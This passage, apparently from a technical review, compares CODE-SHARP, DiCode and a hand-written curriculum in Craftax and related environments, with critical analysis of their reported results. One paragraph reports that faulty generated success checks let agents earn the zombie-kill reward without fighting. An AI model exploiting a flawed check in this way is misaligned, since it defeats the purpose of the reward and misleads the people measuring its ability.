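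|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 99.9 | 99.4 | 77.9 | 72.7 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 99.7 | 53.2 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Collect iron | 98.1 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Collect a diamond | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Eat a cow | 65.7 | 57.1 | 85.9 | 94.1 |
| Drink water | 60.5 | 93.4 | 0.4 | 89.2 |
| Defeat a zombie | 13.5 | 1.2 | 86.3 | 97.3 |
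| Wake up after sleep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 85.0 |
| Place a stone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Eat a home-grown plant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Median of all 22 | 94.8 | 38.9 | 15.8 | 8.1 |
| Mean of all 22 | 67.2 | 44.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 |

Bornemann and colleagues emphasize median success rates, where CODE-SHARP's score is six times OMNI's. Its mean success rate is about 1.7 times that of either earlier system. Both figures are correct, but the median here depends heavily on one achievement. The median of 22 achievements is the midpoint between the 11th and 12th best success rates, which for OMNI are placing a furnace (27.3%) and collecting a sapling (4.4%). All the other methods collected saplings more than 99% of the time. If OMNI's agents had done so too, its median would have risen from 15.8% to about 43%, and CODE-SHARP's median would have been just over twice as high. OMNI's mean would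 have risen by only four percentage points.

Counting the achievements learned gives a similar result to comparing the means. At the 20% threshold that Zhang and colleagues used, CODE-SHARP's agents learned 16 of the 22 achievements, OMNI's learned 11 and ELLM's learned 10.

### Good at tools, poor at staying alive

The results differ sharply between two groups of achievements, which the overall averages don't show. Thirteen of the achievements involve gathering materials, placing a table or furnace, and making tools. CODE-SHARP's agents averaged 91.6% on these, compared with 52.7% for OMNI and 23.4% for ELLM. The other nine cover food, water, sleep, plants, fighting and placing a stone. ELLM averaged 63.4% on these, about twice CODE-SHARP's 31.9%, and OMNI averaged 19.8%.

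This split is consistent with how the systems work. ELLM bases its goals on the current scene, so many of them take few steps and no tools. CODE-SHARP's chains of prerequisites help most when a goal needs many earlier steps. CODE-SHARP made both iron tools about 95% of the time, while neither of the other systems ever collected iron.

The diamond figure of 16% is an average over runs that varied widely, and the best run reached 39%. The comparison includes no agent trained on the native reward, but Naderi and colleagues' plain PPO agent needed a billion steps to reach 14.9% in the same game. CODE-SHARP therefore seems to have reached a similar level with about a tenth of the training. The two results are only roughly comparable, because CODE-SHARP's agents have a network with a memory of earlier steps and pursue the diamond on command, while the PPO agent tries to collect as many of the 22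 achievements as it can.

None of the four methods produced an agent that ate a plant it had grown, and neither did plain PPO on the native reward with a similar amount of training. CODE-SHARP's training schedule may partly explain its failure, because the schedule drops a target after 200 steps without progress and a sapling takes several hundred steps to ripen.

A faulty success check probably explains part of the zombie result. Some of the generated programs for killing creatures counted any disappearance as a kill, but the game also removes creatures that are out of the agent's sight. An agent could therefore earn the reward without fighting, while the real achievement requires killing a zombie. In a published archive from full Craftax, the skill for killing a zombie mistakenly sends the agent to look for stone, although zombies appear on grass.

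Other low scores may come from runs in which the language model never proposed the skill. CODE-SHARP's agents planted a sapling 39.8% of the time, which is what five runs would average if two almost always succeeded and three always failed. Placing a stone is easy for an agent that can mine stone and place a furnace, so the score of zero for that skill is more likely because it was missing from the archive than because the agent couldn't learn it.

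Some scores also depend on how the test chooses which skill to run. For each achievement, it runs the discovered skill with the most similar name, so a poor match can lower the score for something the agents do easily. The agents made a wooden pickaxe 99.9% of the time but collected wood only 89.2% of the time, although the pickaxe requires wood.

The language model proposed most of the crafting goals without seeing the designers' list, so it did agree with them. But this is limited evidence of its judgement, because the source code it read contained the recipes, and a model that works through every recipe in a crafting game will arrive at most of the crafting achievements. Without that code, the archive had no working skills for iron tools. CODE-SHARP never managed to place a stone or sleep until morning, neither of which requires a recipe.

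### Flat programs and changing rules

CODE-FRP tests how much the form of the skills matters. The drop from 94.7% to 16.5% on the iron pickaxe must come from the way the program directs the agent, since nothing else changes. But CODE-FRP's agent had trained with SHARPs and had no chance to adapt to flat programs. An agent trained on flat programs from the start might have done better, or might never have reached iron.

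The flat programs did better than SHARPs in one case, drinking water. The agent drank 93.4% of the time with the flat programs and 60.5% with SHARPs. It clearly knew how to drink, so some of the SHARPs' prerequisites must have been wrong and got in the way.

XLand-MiniGrid is a harder test of this because the rules change every episode. Bornemann and colleagues ran CODE-SHARP and OMNI for 40 rounds and again trained for 100 million steps. They had no stored answers for ELLM, and generating them took nine days. They used their own list of 20 goals as the human standard.

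| XLand-MiniGrid, 20 goals | CODE-SHARP | CODE-FRP | OMNI | ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median success, % | 79.2 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 29.7 |
| Mean success, % | 61.6 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 45.4 |

The median again makes CODE-SHARP's lead over ELLM look larger than the mean does, at 2.7-fold rather than 1.4-fold. On nine of the 20 goals, all objects to pick up, both systems usually succeeded, with CODE-SHARP averaging 95% and ELLM 88%. On the other eleven, which mostly require making something or opening a door, CODE-SHARP averaged 34% and ELLM 10%. The median falls between the 10th and 11th highest success rates, just below the nine easier goals, where the two systems differ most.

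OMNI did badly because its fixed sequences can't follow the changing recipes. Its agents got the red key in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 7.5% for ELLM and 37.5% for CODE-SHARP. (The main text of *CODE-SHARP* gives ELLM 0.6%, but the full results list that figure for CODE-FRP.) CODE-SHARP's agents unlocked the blue door in only 13.1% of episodes and the red door in only 3.7%, and no method's agents ever obtained the blue pyramid.

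The pattern also holds outside grid worlds. Before any run in AI2-THOR, the simulated kitchen, Bornemann and colleagues wrote 98 achievements, such as putting food in the fridge or filling a cup. CODE-SHARP saw the kitchen's initial state but not the full source code. Its agents had a median success rate of 66.7% and a mean of 56.1%. ELLM and OMNI both had a median of zero, with means of 22.0% and 20.1% respectively. On tasks needing three interactions, CODE-SHARP reached 34.2%, while neither of the others exceeded 3%.

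### Four long tasks in full Craftax

The comparison with the native reward comes from a much longer experiment. CODE-SHARP ran for 100 rounds of proposals and 85 rounds of revisions, and its agent trained for two billion steps, which took about three days. It discovered 90 skills on average. Bornemann and colleagues then set four tasks, each made of stages that the agent must complete in order:

- **Crafting** has five stages: a wooden, a stone and an iron pickaxe, then an iron sword and iron armour.
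- **Dungeon** has 11, in which the agent makes tools, torches and arrows, loots a potion underground, kills two orcs, and returns to the surface to eat.
- **Mines** has ten, which lead past eight orcs into the Gnomish Mines, where the agent has to place a torch, hunt a bat, drink, and find a diamond.
- **Navigation** has six, which take the agent down to the sewers to find an enchantment table.

CODE-SHARP's agent didn't train on these tasks. Instead, a language model that Bornemann and colleagues call the policy planner wrote a program for each task, in the same form as a SHARP. The planner read the game's source code, the list of stages, and the archive with its success rates.

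The program for Navigation first requires full water and food levels and a stone sword, none of which the task mentions. It then takes the agent down one floor at a time and requires eight kills before each of the last two descents. The planner had no skill for finding an enchantment table, so it used one for entering a new room in the dungeon. That skill was written for the first floor below the surface, but the planner used it on the third.

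The main comparison was with an agent that trained on the native reward for two billion steps and then on each task separately for another 100 million. Each score is the geometric mean of the success rates on a task's stages.

| Task | CODE-SHARP with planner | Native reward, then task training |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 66.5 | 58.1 |
| Dungeon | 87.4 | 77.1 |
| Mines | 35.6 | 39.2 |
| Navigation | 12.7 | 17.3 |
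| Average | 50.55 | 47.9 |

The other methods did much worse. Agents trained only on the four tasks averaged 12.2. On Crafting, they made a stone pickaxe 97.7% of the time but never made an iron one, even after two billion steps. The task didn't reward the steps in between, which was also the problem for the agents that earned a point only for placing a furnace.

Bornemann and colleagues also had a language model play directly, using ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions. It averaged 6.7. On Crafting, it always made the wooden pickaxe, usually made the stone one, and made the iron one a third of the time. They conclude that language models are more useful for discovering skills than for playing, but a stronger model could change the result.

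### How close is the match?

Bornemann and colleagues describe CODE-SHARP as matching agents trained on the native reward. The averages support that, but the uncertainty is large. The Crafting results show how large, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Crafting stage | CODE-SHARP, % | Native reward, then task training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 92.6 (80.9–98.8) | 98.7 (98.3–99.0) |
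| Stone pickaxe | 87.5 (65.9–98.6) | 96.0 (95.3–96.9) |
| Iron pickaxe | 75.8 (51.7–93.0) | 84.8 (83.5–86.1) |
| Iron sword | 69.7 (48.5–86.4) | 65.9 (64.1–67.9) |
| Iron armour | 34.9 (21.2–48.6) | 12.2 (10.6–14.0) |
| Task score | 66.5 (48.2–80.0) | 58.1 (56.3–60.0) |

CODE-SHARP's interval for the task score is 32 points wide and contains the other method's entire interval. It comes from three training runs with three planner programs each. Programs that share a trained agent aren't independent, so the real uncertainty may be greater. These results are consistent with CODE-SHARP being either clearly better or somewhat worse on Crafting.

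The clearest difference is in iron armour, which CODE-SHARP's agents made nearly three times as often as agents trained on the native reward, with intervals that don't overlap. The native-reward agents made all three pickaxes more often, and a plain average of the five stages puts the two methods almost level, at 72.1% and 71.5%.

The test probably favoured CODE-SHARP because the researchers didn't let any agent's health fall below a minimum. They did this to study skill discovery without episodes ending early, and they applied it to the rival methods too. But it removed much of the need to eat, drink and fight well, which were the weakest skills of CODE-SHARP's agents in Craftax-Classic. Agents that can't die also have more time to finish a long chain of crafting steps.

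Only CODE-SHARP and CODE-FRP had the planner, so the planner might explain some of CODE-SHARP's results. Bornemann and colleagues respond that CODE-FRP used the same planner programs and averaged 14.1. That shows the planner isn't enough by itself, but not how much it adds when the skills are good. In another of their tests, a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, did the planning with the same archive, and the average fell from 50.55 to 42.2. That drop is about three times the gap between CODE-SHARP and the agents trained on the native reward. Crafting improved from 66.5 to 76.0, but Dungeon fell to 65.4, Mines to 24.1 and Navigation to 3.4. The smaller model often failed to add useful preparation, such as making a weapon first.

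The planner gave CODE-SHARP's agents an advantage in this comparison, but the rival agents had one too, because they practiced each task for 100 million steps before the test while CODE-SHARP's agents had no task training. Even with the planner's help, it is impressive that CODE-SHARP's agents performed in the same range.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Bornemann and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, following the approach of an earlier skill-learning system called MaestroMotif. They limited them to the first four of the nine floors because no trained agent they knew of had gone deeper. The tasks include a lot of crafting, which is CODE-SHARP's strength. They also measure something different from the native return, so an agent could match its rival on all four tasks and still collect fewer of the 226 available points.

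The native reward did better only on the two tasks that go deepest, Mines and Navigation. Bornemann and colleagues suggest that it gave agents a direct incentive to explore further down, which fits with its larger rewards for the lower floors. The intervals are too wide to confirm the advantage, but a human-designed reward would be expected to help most on these tasks.

### How much is due to the skills themselves?

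The language model wrote the skills, but people designed how the agent practised them. When Bornemann and colleagues removed parts of that training method, agents using the same skill archive scored much lower. Removing only the preference for rare opportunities put CODE-SHARP well below the 47.9 scored by agents trained on the native reward. The lowest score after such a removal, 13.50, was close to the 12.2 of agents trained on the tasks alone.

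The archive still matters, because the training method needs skills to choose between and prerequisites to identify which opportunities are rare. But the language model's choice of skills can't alone explain the result.

The comparison also gave these training methods only to CODE-SHARP's agent. An agent can receive larger rewards for achievements with low success rates, and a new goal when it completes the old one, without a language model. A more informative baseline would have used the full training method and the planner with human-written skills. The difference between that agent's performance and that of CODE-SHARP's agent would show how much the language model's own choices contributed.

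The choice of language model mattered, mainly for the deeper floors. Bornemann and colleagues had Qwen3-30B discover skills for 60 rounds and kept the large model as planner. The resulting archive averaged 35.3, compared with 48.15 for one that the large model built in the same number of rounds. Crafting was nearly the same, at 67.1 and 67.8, but Mines fell from 30.9 to 10.9. The small model had trouble recognising duplicates and kept proposing minor variations of skills it already had.

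Progress had slowed by the time the large model reached 48.15. Its last 40 rounds added only 2.4 points to the average. Mines gained the most, with 4.6 points, while Crafting fell by about one. This would roughly fit early rounds covering the surface skills and later ones covering the lower floors, but the gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

Revision produced about 20 improved skills per run, and the agent's average success rate on those skills rose from 24.3% to 41.0%. Most of the successful revisions reordered the conditions, added a missing prerequisite or replaced a badly chosen one. In XLand-MiniGrid, the revised skills used in the test were more than twice as successful as the originals. Some of this gain may be luck, since picking the best of five noisy results tends to overstate the improvement.

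### Skills that the designers didn't list

A good skill earns no credit if it isn't on the designers' list, and one of CODE-SHARP's archives contains a clear example. The Gnomish Mines are completely dark except around the ladder where the agent arrives. The agent can see almost nothing there without torches, and it has to bring the materials to make them from higher floors.

CODE-SHARP first discovered a skill called MoveToEdgeOfLightLevel2, which succeeds when the agent reaches a tile where the light level is below 0.5. It then used that skill to build another, PlaceTorchAtEdgeLevel2, which requires the agent to be at the edge of the light and to have a torch. If the agent isn't at the edge, it should carry out the first skill, and if it has no torch, it should make one.

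Together, the two programs make the agent explore, although neither refers to exploration. When the agent places a torch at the edge of the lit area, its surroundings become bright, so the condition that it be at the edge no longer holds. If the skill is needed again, the transition operator sends the agent to the new edge, which is further out, and the agent places another torch there. The lit area keeps growing because each success makes the condition false. The same mechanism sends an agent back for wood after it builds a table.

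The native reward has nothing equivalent. It rewards the first torch, but further torches earn nothing unless they lead to another achievement. The archive later gained more skills involving the light, including one for moving back into the lit area and several for checking whether a new torch had revealed the next ladder.

Bornemann and colleagues call such behaviours unexpected and innovative. The skill is missing from the designers' list, but lighting a cave torch by torch is ordinary play in Minecraft, and a language model has probably read many descriptions of it. Its practical value is also uncertain, since the agents trained on the native reward scored 39.2 on Mines without it, compared with 35.6 for CODE-SHARP. The loop also stops when the torches run out, because the wood for more is on the surface.

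More than a third of the skills in the same archive are for the Gnomish Mines, and some are as narrow as turning to face a ladder. But the archive has no skill for mining a diamond, planting a sapling, drinking a potion or learning a spell, all of which are on the designers' list. Another run found a skill for looting potions, so what an archive covers depends partly on chance.

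## Can a language model build the training worlds as well?

Every episode of Craftax starts on the surface with an empty inventory. An agent that needs practice at fighting orcs must first gather wood, make tools and find the ladder to the dungeon each time, so most of its practice goes into steps it has already mastered. CODE-SHARP keeps this starting point, while DiCode has a language model write variants of the game that start the agent close to the hard part, such as in the dungeon with a stone sword.

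DiCode is meant to raise the agent's return in the original game, while CODE-SHARP is meant to find new skills. DiCode's language model chooses the order and conditions of practice, but the goal in each training world consists of one or more of the 67 achievements set by the game's designers. The agent earns the game's native reward throughout.

### What the model can change

Mitsides and colleagues give the model a programming interface that controls three things:

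- **The starting state.** The program can choose the floor, fill the agent's inventory, and place blocks or creatures on the map.
- **The rules.** Twelve settings control such things as how much damage creatures do, how quickly the agent gets hungry, and how many kills open the ladder to the next floor.
- **The goal.** The program lists the achievements that the agent must complete to succeed.

The original game engine runs every world, so the model can make zombies weaker but can't give them new abilities, such as flight. It also can't change a recipe by mistake, so what the agent learns about crafting still holds in the real game. What the agent learns about danger may not hold, because a generated world can have fewer or weaker enemies.

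A training world in DiCode is a program that builds a new layout for every episode, so the agent can't succeed by memorising where things are.

### One cycle

The archive begins with four simple worlds that people wrote. Each new world is derived from an older one.

DiCode considers a world as a parent only if the agent succeeds in it at least 50% of the time and in each of its existing children less than 25% of the time. A world with no children only has to meet the first condition. DiCode then picks among the qualifying worlds with probability proportional to the learnability score, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate. Since p is at least 0.5 here, the score favours worlds that the agent has only recently learned to complete. For example, DiCode picks a world with a 55% success rate (score 0.2475) about five times as often as one with a 95% rate (score 0.0475).

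The rule about children spreads the effort across branches. Once the agent's success rate in a child reaches 25%, the parent no longer qualifies, and the child qualifies only when that rate reaches 50%. Between those two rates, neither world is used to extend the branch while the agent practises. The drawback is that a world the agent fails at first rarely becomes a parent later. In runs that Zhu and colleagues based on DiCode, 58% of the worlds the agent passed in their first training session later qualified as parents, compared with 7.5% of those it failed.

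**Describing a child.** The model reads the game's rules, the parent's description, and two lists of the agent's success rates, one from the parent world and one from the original game. A list might show that the agent collects wood in 100% of episodes, places a table in 85.5% and makes a wooden pickaxe in 45%. The prompt offers four ways to proceed:

- keep the goal but make the world easier;
- reduce the goal to an earlier step;
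- add one new requirement;
- change the layout or difficulty, if the agent does well in the parent world but poorly in the original game.

According to the prompt, the model should make only one main change and use the starting inventory to skip whatever the agent has mastered. The prompt also includes a warning that if the agent is good at a skill in the original game but bad at it in the parent world, the parent world is probably badly designed.

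**Writing and checking the code.** In a second request, DiCode asks the model to turn the description into a Python program. The agent then plays the new world briefly, and DiCode discards any program that crashes. About 60% pass. DiCode requests 12 programs for every 10 places, so it fills about seven on average and gives the rest to older worlds. Unlike CODE-SHARP, DiCode doesn't ask the model to fix broken programs, because Mitsides and colleagues found that repairs weren't worth the computing time.

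**Training.** A training session consists of 100 rounds of PPO, or about 13 million steps, across 1,024 copies of the game. The original game always gets 20% of the copies. New worlds arrive every second session and take up to 53%, which leaves 27% for older ones. In the other sessions, older worlds get the remaining 80%. DiCode chooses the older worlds mainly by learnability score, with some preference for those the agent hasn't practised lately. Each generated world gets about 55 copies, so the agent has roughly 700,000 steps of practice in a new world during its first session.

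The 20% share limits how far the agent can adapt to worlds that are easier than the original game. It also supplies the success rates from the original game that the language model reads before writing the next world.

### Why reaching the goal pays a bonus

The agent earns the native reward in every world, except for achievements that its starting state already satisfies. When it completes the goal, the episode ends and it receives a bonus. In session t, the bonus is

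$$B_t = \max(d,\ 2R_{t-1})$$

where R is the agent's average return in the original game during the previous session and d is a fixed minimum.

Suppose the goal is to make iron armour, which is worth three points in the native reward. The agent already knows how to earn points by drinking, eating and collecting materials, but making the armour would end the episode and forfeit any points it could still earn. Without a bonus, it could do better by making the armour last or not at all. If the agent averages 30 points in the original game, the bonus is 60, much more than it could expect to earn by playing on. The bonus grows with the agent's return, so it stays larger than those expected earnings as the agent improves.

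If the agent ignored a goal, the language model would also get misleading feedback. An agent that made armour in only 5% of episodes might find it too hard to make, or might be collecting easier points instead. The feedback would be the same in both cases, so the model might simplify a world that was already easy enough. Mitsides and colleagues justify the bonus with this argument but report no run without the bonus, so the size of its effect is unknown.

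### Four worlds, with less and less help

The language model can also withdraw help once the agent no longer needs it. Mitsides and colleagues illustrate this with four worlds from a single archive:

| | World 112 | World 143 | World 287 | World 532 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | surface | surface | surface | dungeon |
| Materials | 3 iron, 3 coal | 5 wood, 5 stone | 5 wood, 5 stone | 8 wood, 12 stone, 1 iron, 1 coal |
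| Tools | stone pickaxe | wooden pickaxe | wooden pickaxe | stone pickaxe, stone sword |
| Table and furnace | provided | agent builds them | agent builds them | provided |
| Spawn setting for zombies and other melee creatures (normal = 1) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Ladder down | open | open | opens after 8 kills | open |
| Goal | make iron armour, enter the dungeon | the same, plus table, furnace, coal and iron | make iron armour, defeat a zombie and a skeleton, enter the dungeon | enter the Gnomish Mines, defeat a gnome warrior |

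In world 112, the agent starts beside a crafting table and a furnace, with exactly the iron and coal needed for a piece of armour. It only has to craft the armour and find the ladder, so a few lucky actions are enough for a first success.

The model wrote world 143 as a child of world 112, after the agent had become good at that easier version. The iron, the coal and both workstations are no longer provided, and the agent has a wooden pickaxe, which can't mine iron. It has to build a table, make a stone pickaxe, find three pieces of coal and three of iron, build a furnace, and craft the armour. Its starting materials cover the table, the pickaxe and the furnace, so it can still skip gathering wood. Zombies appear at their normal rate. The model made several changes at once, although the prompt limited it to one main change.

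World 287 has the same starting inventory as world 143, which suggests that it descends from that world. The new difficulty is combat, because the agent must kill eight enemies to open the ladder. Craftax also triples the rate at which creatures appear on a floor until the agent has made the required kills. Together with the higher setting, this makes a new zombie 3.6 times as likely to appear at any moment as in world 143. In the original game, the ladder on the surface is open from the start, so world 287 is harder in that respect. The extra fighting could still be useful, because the ladders further down require eight kills.

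World 532 has a different parent. It starts the agent in the dungeon with the tools a competent player would have by then, so the agent can practise fighting gnomes without first playing through the surface. It provides one piece of iron and one of coal, enough for an iron sword or an iron pickaxe but not both.

The crash test doesn't check whether a world matches its description, and these examples contain several mistakes. The description of world 143 says one piece of coal is enough for iron armour, but the recipe takes three. World 532 is supposed to require an iron sword, but its goal doesn't include one, so the agent can succeed with the stone sword it already has. The same program places two gnome warriors around the middle of the Mines as if the ladder were there, but the game puts the ladder in a random place. Building the interface on a working game makes many of the model's errors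 harmless. These mistakes don't ruin the practice, because the engine applies the real recipe and the Mines produce gnomes anyway.

The researchers chose these four worlds as illustrations, but there is evidence that the training worlds generally got harder as the agent improved. On the project's website, which also has the full archives of five runs, Mitsides and colleagues report that the average success rate across the training worlds stayed near 50% throughout training. If the worlds had stopped getting harder, the rate should have climbed. Part of this stability is automatic, though, because DiCode is more likely to replay worlds with success rates near 50%.

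### Results in the original game

Mitsides and colleagues trained DiCode's agent eight times, for two billion steps each, with Qwen3-235B as the language model. They tested every agent on the same 1,024 new worlds of ordinary Craftax. All the methods they compared used PPO and the same network, which has a memory of recent steps.

One baseline was plain PPO, trained on the native reward. The other three were automatic curricula that decide which of Craftax's random maps the agent plays. The first keeps drawing new batches of maps, the second replays the maps where the agent seems to have the most room to improve, and the third chooses maps by learnability score.

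| In the original game | DiCode | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 48.55 | 41.59 |
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The best baseline for return was plain PPO, so choosing among maps didn't improve return. This makes sense, because a different map moves the trees and the lava but leaves every prerequisite in place. The baseline figure looks reliable, since Zhu and colleagues trained plain PPO for the same number of steps with the same kind of network, and their three runs averaged 41.91.

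DiCode's return is about 17% higher, although its agents spent only about 400 million of their two billion steps in the original game. Practice in altered worlds therefore carried over well to the original game. The five achievements in the table, worth three points each, together account for about 2.5 of the seven points gained. The rest must come from completing other achievements more often.

The gnome results are the most interesting because they suggest a new ability. Agents only meet gnomes in the Mines, so entering the Mines more often explains some of the difference, but not all of it. DiCode's agents defeated a gnome warrior in nearly half the episodes in which they entered the Mines. At that rate, a baseline that entered in 9% of episodes would have defeated a warrior in about 4% of episodes, rather than in none. In Zhu and colleagues' plain PPO runs, agents entered the Mines in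 1,668 of 30,720 test episodes and never defeated a warrior.

Plain PPO and DiCode trained for the same number of steps, but on the same hardware PPO took about nine hours and DiCode about 32. Only 1.9 of DiCode's hours were spent waiting for the language model, because it writes new worlds while the agent trains. Recompiling the game each time new world code arrived took another 14.4 hours, and training was also slower because the copies of the game were running different worlds.

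Plain PPO could use that time for more training. Zhu and colleagues cite a result by Gautier Hamon, whose similar PPO agent reached 20.6% of the maximum return after four billion steps, or about 46.6 points. That is much closer to DiCode's 48.55. Based on the timings above, four billion steps of plain PPO would take about 18 hours. The software and tests may differ, but much of DiCode's advantage in return might disappear if both methods had equal computing time. Hamon's figure is an average return, so it doesn't show whether longer training also teaches an agent to beat gnomes.

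### Which parts matter

Mitsides and colleagues also removed or weakened parts of DiCode, with five runs for each version. The figures after the ± are standard errors.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 ± 0.49 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 ± 0.41 |
| Smaller model, 80 billion parameters | 45.88 ± 0.40 |
| Smaller model, 30 billion parameters | 44.38 ± 0.66 |
| Goals only, in unchanged worlds | 42.82 ± 0.39 |
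| No information about the agent or a parent world | 41.12 ± 0.77 |
| Plain PPO | 41.59 |

In the goals-only version, one of the two weakest, the model still saw the agent's success rates and chose a goal for each world, and the agent still earned the bonus. But the model couldn't change the starting state or the rules, and the return was only 1.2 points above plain PPO's. Setting iron armour as the goal doesn't help an agent much if it still has to complete every earlier step first.

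In the version without information about the agent's abilities, the model could still change the worlds freely, but the agent's return was no better than with plain PPO. The model's general knowledge of the game and its ability to build worlds therefore weren't enough. DiCode's gain depends on combining that ability with up-to-date information about the agent.

This last test removed both the parent world and the success rates, so it can't show which mattered more. The model was also prompted to pick a part of the game at random. A model asked to plan a sequence from easy to hard, still without feedback, might have done better. The result is therefore good evidence against random practice worlds, but weaker against a curriculum planned in advance.

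Choosing parents at random lowered return by only about two points, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%, and against archers from 11.2% to 0.1%. Many different worlds can teach the early game, so a poor choice of parent does little harm there. A useful gnome world probably has to build on one the agent has just learned to handle. This loss barely affects average return, because the two gnome achievements account for less than one point of the difference.

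Return fell with each smaller model, and Mitsides and colleagues conclude that curriculum quality scales directly with the model's reasoning ability. But they tested only three models, and the gap between the two smaller ones is less than twice its standard error, so the effect of model size is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues ran a version of DiCode with a 14-billion-parameter model, and its three runs averaged a return of 44.5, about the same as the 30-billion model. Their agents also defeated a gnome warrior in about 17% of episodes, slightly more often than the agents trained with the largest model. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but a small model can evidently write worlds that teach late skills. The larger model's advantage in return seems to come from something other than teaching those skills.

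### About a fifth of the maximum

A return of 48.55 is about 21% of the 226 points available in Craftax, compared with about 18% for plain PPO. DiCode's new successes against gnomes are in the Gnomish Mines, the third of nine floors. The 24 achievements in the two hardest classes are worth 147 points, and nearly all of those points are still unearned.

The programming interface would let the model write a world that starts in the ice realm with diamond armour, so the interface isn't what keeps the agent from getting deeper. But DiCode builds only on worlds where the agent already succeeds at least half the time, and its prompt favours small steps, so the curriculum moves to deeper levels gradually.

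Practice on a deep floor would also help only if the agent could reach that floor in the original game. To leave the Mines, it has to kill eight enemies in the dark, using equipment it has made itself, with enough food and water to survive. A generated world can provide the equipment and open the ladder, but the test does neither. DiCode's agents enter the Mines in only about a third of episodes, so even perfect play from there would affect only those episodes. Zhu and colleagues' hand-written curriculum reached a similar return of 46.70.

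## Does a curriculum written by hand do as well?

Mitsides and colleagues found that DiCode's agents earned about 17% more than the best baseline, but none of the baselines was a human-designed curriculum. One was plain training on the native reward, and the other three only choose among random maps. Matthews and colleagues had found in 2024 that curricula that choose among random maps made little progress in full Craftax, so these were weak baselines. DiCode's results therefore don't show whether a language model designs practice better than a person who knows the game.

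The hand-written Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum by Zhu and colleagues, which uses no language model, is the closest thing to that missing comparison. It trains the same kind of network as DiCode for the same two billion steps. However, its design isn't fully independent, because Zhu and colleagues built it on DiCode's code after studying where a version of DiCode with a small language model went wrong.

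### How the rules build a curriculum

The 147 base tasks come from the game's list of 67 achievements, and each task has one achievement as its goal. Twelve achievements are crafting recipes, such as the iron pickaxe or torches, and get three tasks each, for a total of 36. Another eight are entries to the floors below the surface and get eight tasks each, for a total of 64. The eight tasks for a floor differ in how many enemies the agent has already killed on the floor above and in whether the game starts out easier than normal. The remaining 47 achievements get one task each. Every second session, the program can also add as many as three variants, for example with extra materials or with ore close by.

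The "harvest" in the name refers to the starting states. At the end of each training session, the program records the agent's floor, kills on every floor, materials, tools, armour and other equipment in each of the 1,024 copies of the game. It doesn't record the map or the agent's position and health. Each practice episode starts the agent with the kills and possessions from one of these records, on a newly generated map of the same floor. For instance, one task for entering the Gnomish Mines starts the agent in the dungeon with three to five of the eight kills needed to open the ladder.

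DiCode's language model can give the agent a diamond sword before the agent has ever made one. The hand-written curriculum mostly returns the agent to situations it has reached by itself, so the agent can't practice on a deep floor until it has reached that floor in at least one copy of the game.

Some of the floor-entry tasks begin in an easier version of the game, with changes such as weaker enemies and slower hunger. A number σ controls eight such settings together, from 1 (easiest) to 0 (the normal game). The program lowers σ by 0.08 when the agent's success rate on the task averages at least 85% over the last three readings, and raises it by 0.04 when the rate drops below 40%. A task that starts at 1 therefore needs at least 13 reductions to reach the normal game.

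To choose among the open tasks, the program gives each one a score:

$$s = p(1-p)\sum_{b} v_b\,(1-q_b)$$

Here p is the agent's success rate on the practice task, so the first factor is the learnability score. The sum covers the task's own achievement and every achievement that depends on it. For each one, v is its point value in the native reward and q is the agent's success rate on it in the original game. The sum therefore measures how many points the agent is still missing from these achievements.

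Suppose the agent succeeds in half its practice attempts at two tasks, eating a cow and entering the Mines. Learnability alone would treat them as equally useful, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Eating a cow is worth one point, leads to no other tasks, and already happens in 60% of ordinary episodes, so its score is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Entering the Mines is worth three points and happens in 20% of ordinary episodes. It also gives access to three tasks the agent has never managed, involving gnome warriors, gnome archers and bats, each worth three points. If no other later tasks are counted, its score is 0.25 × (3 × 0.8 + 3 × 3) = 2.85.

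A task that the agent has never completed still scores zero, so the program doesn't use scores to choose new tasks. Each session has room for 15 tasks, and open tasks that the agent hasn't yet practised go in first. The program fills the remaining places at random, weighting each task 70% by the rank of its score and 30% by how long ago the agent last practised it.

The "anchor" is the original game, which gets about 20% of the copies, as in DiCode. In the practice tasks, the agent earns the native reward plus 20 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

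### Return compared with plain training and DiCode

Zhu and colleagues trained two groups of three agents with the full curriculum, on different graphics cards, and three agents with plain PPO. They tested each agent ten times on each of 1,024 worlds of ordinary Craftax.

Zhu and colleagues report the standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs differ from one another. For DiCode, Mitsides and colleagues report the standard error, which measures how precisely the average is known and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. DiCode's ± 0.49 from eight runs therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.49 × √8 ≈ 1.39, compared with 0.57 from three runs for the hand-written curriculum. The table gives both measures for every result.

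| | Runs | Average return | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCode, 235-billion-parameter model | 8 | 48.55 | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| Hand-written curriculum, first group | 3 | 46.70 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Hand-written curriculum, second group | 3 | 46.08 | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| DiCode, 80-billion-parameter model | 5 | 45.88 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Plain PPO, trained by Zhu and colleagues | 3 | 41.91 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

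The hand-written curriculum clearly beat plain PPO. The first group's lead was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 6.9), and the second group's was 4.2 (1.6 to 6.8). Halfway through training, the leads were 2.1 and 3.8 points.

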